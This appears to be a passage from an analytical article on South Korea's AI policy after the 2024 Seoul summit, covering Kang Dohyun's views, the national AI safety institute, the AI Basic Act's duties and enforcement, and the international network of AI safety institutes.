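Much of the conversation was about the AI Basic Act, which was still a bill. Kang wanted parliament to pass it as early as possible because he thought the government needed a legal basis for carrying out policy. He called the bill "basically a law for the promotion of innovative policies" with "a minimum amount of regulation", and said it would clearly not bring in rules like the European Union's. He saw no point in asking whether South Korea would end up closer to the American or the European model. He said the country needed a system that fitted its own circumstances, and that it was balancing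 support for research and innovation against the protection of users.

Yoo observed that Kang repeatedly played down strict regulation of businesses but "stopped short of saying" that support for industry came at the expense of managing risk. In the published interview, Kang did not say what the government would do if the two aims conflicted. He also did not name any specific danger from advanced models, although the ministers in Seoul had named two in May.

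Kang expected a new presidential committee to coordinate AI policy and make the main decisions, while existing agencies continued their current work. Yoo compared this with the British system, though Kang did not. The government could not pass the AI bill alone because the opposition controlled parliament after a landslide win in the April election.

Yoon had suggested in a speech in Paris that the UN might host a new organisation to set digital norms. Kang still regarded a global agency as a valid ultimate goal, but he did not think the case for one was ready. He thought countries first needed a clearer idea of what AI would do for humanity and what threats it might pose. Until then, he wanted them to use existing bodies, including the UN, groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD, and forums on particular subjects. He said "we may reach the conclusion" that a new agency is necessary "at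 some point in time".

Kang thought South Korea could be a bridge between developed and developing countries, and between countries with leading AI developers and those without. In support, he pointed out that the country had risen within two generations to become a maker of advanced chips and large AI models. He did not propose a specific programme for this role.

He also returned to AI's use of electricity, adding that algorithms had become too heavy and that chip designs would soon reach their limits. He saw this as an opening for Korean companies, which were working on lower-power chips and on small language models for particular tasks.

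### The AI safety institute

Kang told Yoo that the government aimed to open an AI safety institute by the end of 2024. An official in the president's office had given the same timetable in May, when Yoon announced the plan at the leaders' session, and had said the institute would be a national research institution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. The official expected it to work with the safety centres that companies and universities were already setting up. The government was still discussing where to put it and how to pay for it.

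The next day, Lee Jong-ho said the state laboratory ETRI would host the institute. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, within the deadline, in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, rather than at ETRI's base in Daejeon.

MSIT described the institute as a follow-up to the summit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*. The institute would study risks such as misuse and loss of control, and join the international network of similar bodies. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He said the institute would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". Twenty-four organisations, including Naver, KT, Kakao and several leading universities, signed an agreement to work together on research, policy and testing.

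*Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, The Asia Business Daily's report on the opening ceremony, does not mention Kang among the officials it names. The most senior MSIT representative in the report was Ryu Kwang-jun, the vice-ministerial official in charge of research programmes. Yeom Jae-ho, who had chaired the discussion of Kang's keynote in May, attended as vice chairman of the new National AI Committee.

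Kim's early plans included working with Japan and Singapore, which had agreed to study with him why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages and cultures. The ministers in Seoul had wanted tests to cover this subject. He had also talked to European officials about how Korean companies could gain exemptions from the EU's AI rules. Seeking exemptions was close to Kang's view of AI policy as support for industry, but it could put the institute's staff in an awkward position if their tests showed that a Korean company's model was dangerous.

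The AI Safety Institute has three offices: one for policy and external cooperation, one for evaluation, and one for research. In October 2025 Kim said the institute would receive much more money in 2026, which he planned to spend on testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI.

### The AI Basic Act becomes law

On 24 September 2024, Kang answered questions at the National Assembly science and ICT committee's public hearing on AI and digital inclusion laws. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Minister Kang Dohyun Speaking at the Public Hearing* (2024) is a captioned photograph of him there and does not quote him.

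The committee merged 19 AI bills into one and approved it unanimously on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The legislation and judiciary committee approved the bill on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Between the first vote and the last, Yoon declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. Choi wrote in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the bill still had overwhelming support from both main parties. Kang had asked in April for a law by the end of the year, and he got one, though from an Assembly controlled by the opposition.

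Yoo Sang-im, who had succeeded Lee as science minister, said that enacting the law was "not the end but the beginning", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. Much of the law's detail was still missing. The Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft enforcement decree on 12 November 2025 and took comments until 22 December, one month before the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* found that many practical problems remained after almost 13 months of preparation.

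The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to those that build it into products or services. It covers foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea. Its main duties depend on the kind of AI, as the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) sets out:

| Kind of AI | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that a service uses AI; label its output; give clear notice when sound, images or video could pass for human work |
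| High-impact AI | Check before launch whether the system falls into this class; tell users in advance; explain its results; protect users; provide for human oversight; keep records |
| High-performance AI | Manage risks throughout the system's life; report the results to MSIT |

High-impact AI includes systems used in healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and biometric analysis. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists student assessment and decisions by public institutions that affect people's access to services.

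The high-performance class is for systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training compute may not be enough on its own, because *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria.

Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they had total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, earned 10 billion won from AI services, or averaged a million daily users in Korea at the end of that year.

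### How the Act compares with Kang's description

Kang was right that the law would be much milder than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 7% of their global turnover for the worst violations, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). MSIT has also followed his minimal approach to regulation. It delayed fines for at least a year and said it would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

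The description "basically a law for the promotion of innovative policies" is harder to defend. The Act provides for research, data centres and help for small firms, but it also contains a substantial set of rules. Much like the EU's law, it imposes special duties for sensitive uses and for the largest models. MSIT can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

Businesses and their allies see the Act as regulation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, praised the Act's ambition in combining national strategy, industrial policy and regulation, but warned that its "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine the strategy and industrial policy. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Korean Startup Alliance, said many founders resented having to go first while important details were unsettled. These critics want lighter rules,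 so their complaints are weak evidence of whether the duties are justified, but they do suggest that Kang's description was incomplete.

Kang was describing a proposal in July 2024, four months before the committee merged the 19 bills, so some of the duties may have become stricter after he spoke.

### The first year

With fines on hold, MSIT has spent 2026 mostly giving advice. It published guidelines and set up a help desk run by the Korea Software Industry Association. Amazon Web Services praised the emphasis on guidance over punishment as a useful example for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), though a large cloud company has obvious reasons to like this approach. It is too early to know how well the Act works when MSIT enforces it. Apart from exceptional cases, the first fines could come in late January 2027, and MSIT has said it may extend the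 grace period.

The South Korean government put an amendment to the law into effect on 21 July 2026. Under the amendment, public institutions give priority to considering AI products and services, and people who have difficulty using AI can get support. Companies were still concerned about how to judge whether a system counts as high-impact.

Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a grave risk to national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do. A third would relax the law by removing the labelling duty where AI only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours.

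On 6 November 2026 the South Korean government adopted a framework to stop new AI laws from overlapping. Under it, ministries should first use the Basic Act and other existing laws, and seek separate legislation only where there are gaps, as in defence and national security. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, chaired the meeting that approved the framework, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Ha, a former Naver executive, had joined the panel after Kang's keynote.

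### What became of the Seoul commitments

Governments built the network they had proposed in the Seoul Statement of Intent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, a week before the Korean institute opened, and the United States became its chair. According to Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, the network had ten members by October 2025, and Britain was due to take over its leadership and co-host a meeting in San Diego in December. Kim told Yoo that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy.

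Kim said, however, that the leading institutes were now paying more attention to malicious uses of AI and less to hypothetical threats from the underlying models. The ministers had named two severe risks in Seoul: AI help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human control. The change kept the first near the centre of the network's work but could leave less attention for the second.

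The ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risk made less progress at the Paris summit of February 2025. The Asia Business Daily listed the main initiatives in the declaration that 60 countries adopted there as AI platforms and incubators for the public good, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to monitor its effect on jobs. The list did not include risk thresholds. Britain, co-host of the Seoul summit, and the United States did not join the declaration because they considered it too regulatory. China joined it, though it had not adopted the ministers' statement in Seoul.

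South Korea has since written its own threshold into law, set at 10²⁶ operations used to train a model. The ministers had instead wanted to consider a model's dangerous capabilities and how well safeguards contain them. The bill that would let the state designate high-risk models is closer to that approach.

At the Paris summit, Yoo Sang-im presented the AI Basic Act, a planned national AI computing centre, AI education and a new Digital Inclusion Act as parts of a policy for sustainable AI. The policy still reflected the three Seoul goals, but Yoo emphasized what South Korea was doing at home.

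In February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT published an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. They wanted South Korea to lead cooperation on technology and norms at the UN and the AI summits, starting from an initiative in the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Kang had recommended much the same course to MLex, and the plan's summary does not propose a new global agency. The plan also assigns the National Intelligence Service to prepare, with other agencies, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might create. It calls for a national "superintelligence" research institute by the end of 2026.

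### Kang's departure

Ryu Jemyung succeeded Kang as second vice minister on 29 June 2025, under the new president, Lee Jae Myung. Ryu was another career official with long experience of ICT and AI policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ryu Jemyung Appointed as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT*. The exact date Kang left is unclear, but if he stayed until Ryu's appointment, he served for 16 months.

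He then retired from government and joined Shin & Kim as a senior adviser on AI, digital platforms and communications. He has made no known public remarks about the summit since leaving office, and his biography on the firm's website does not mention it.
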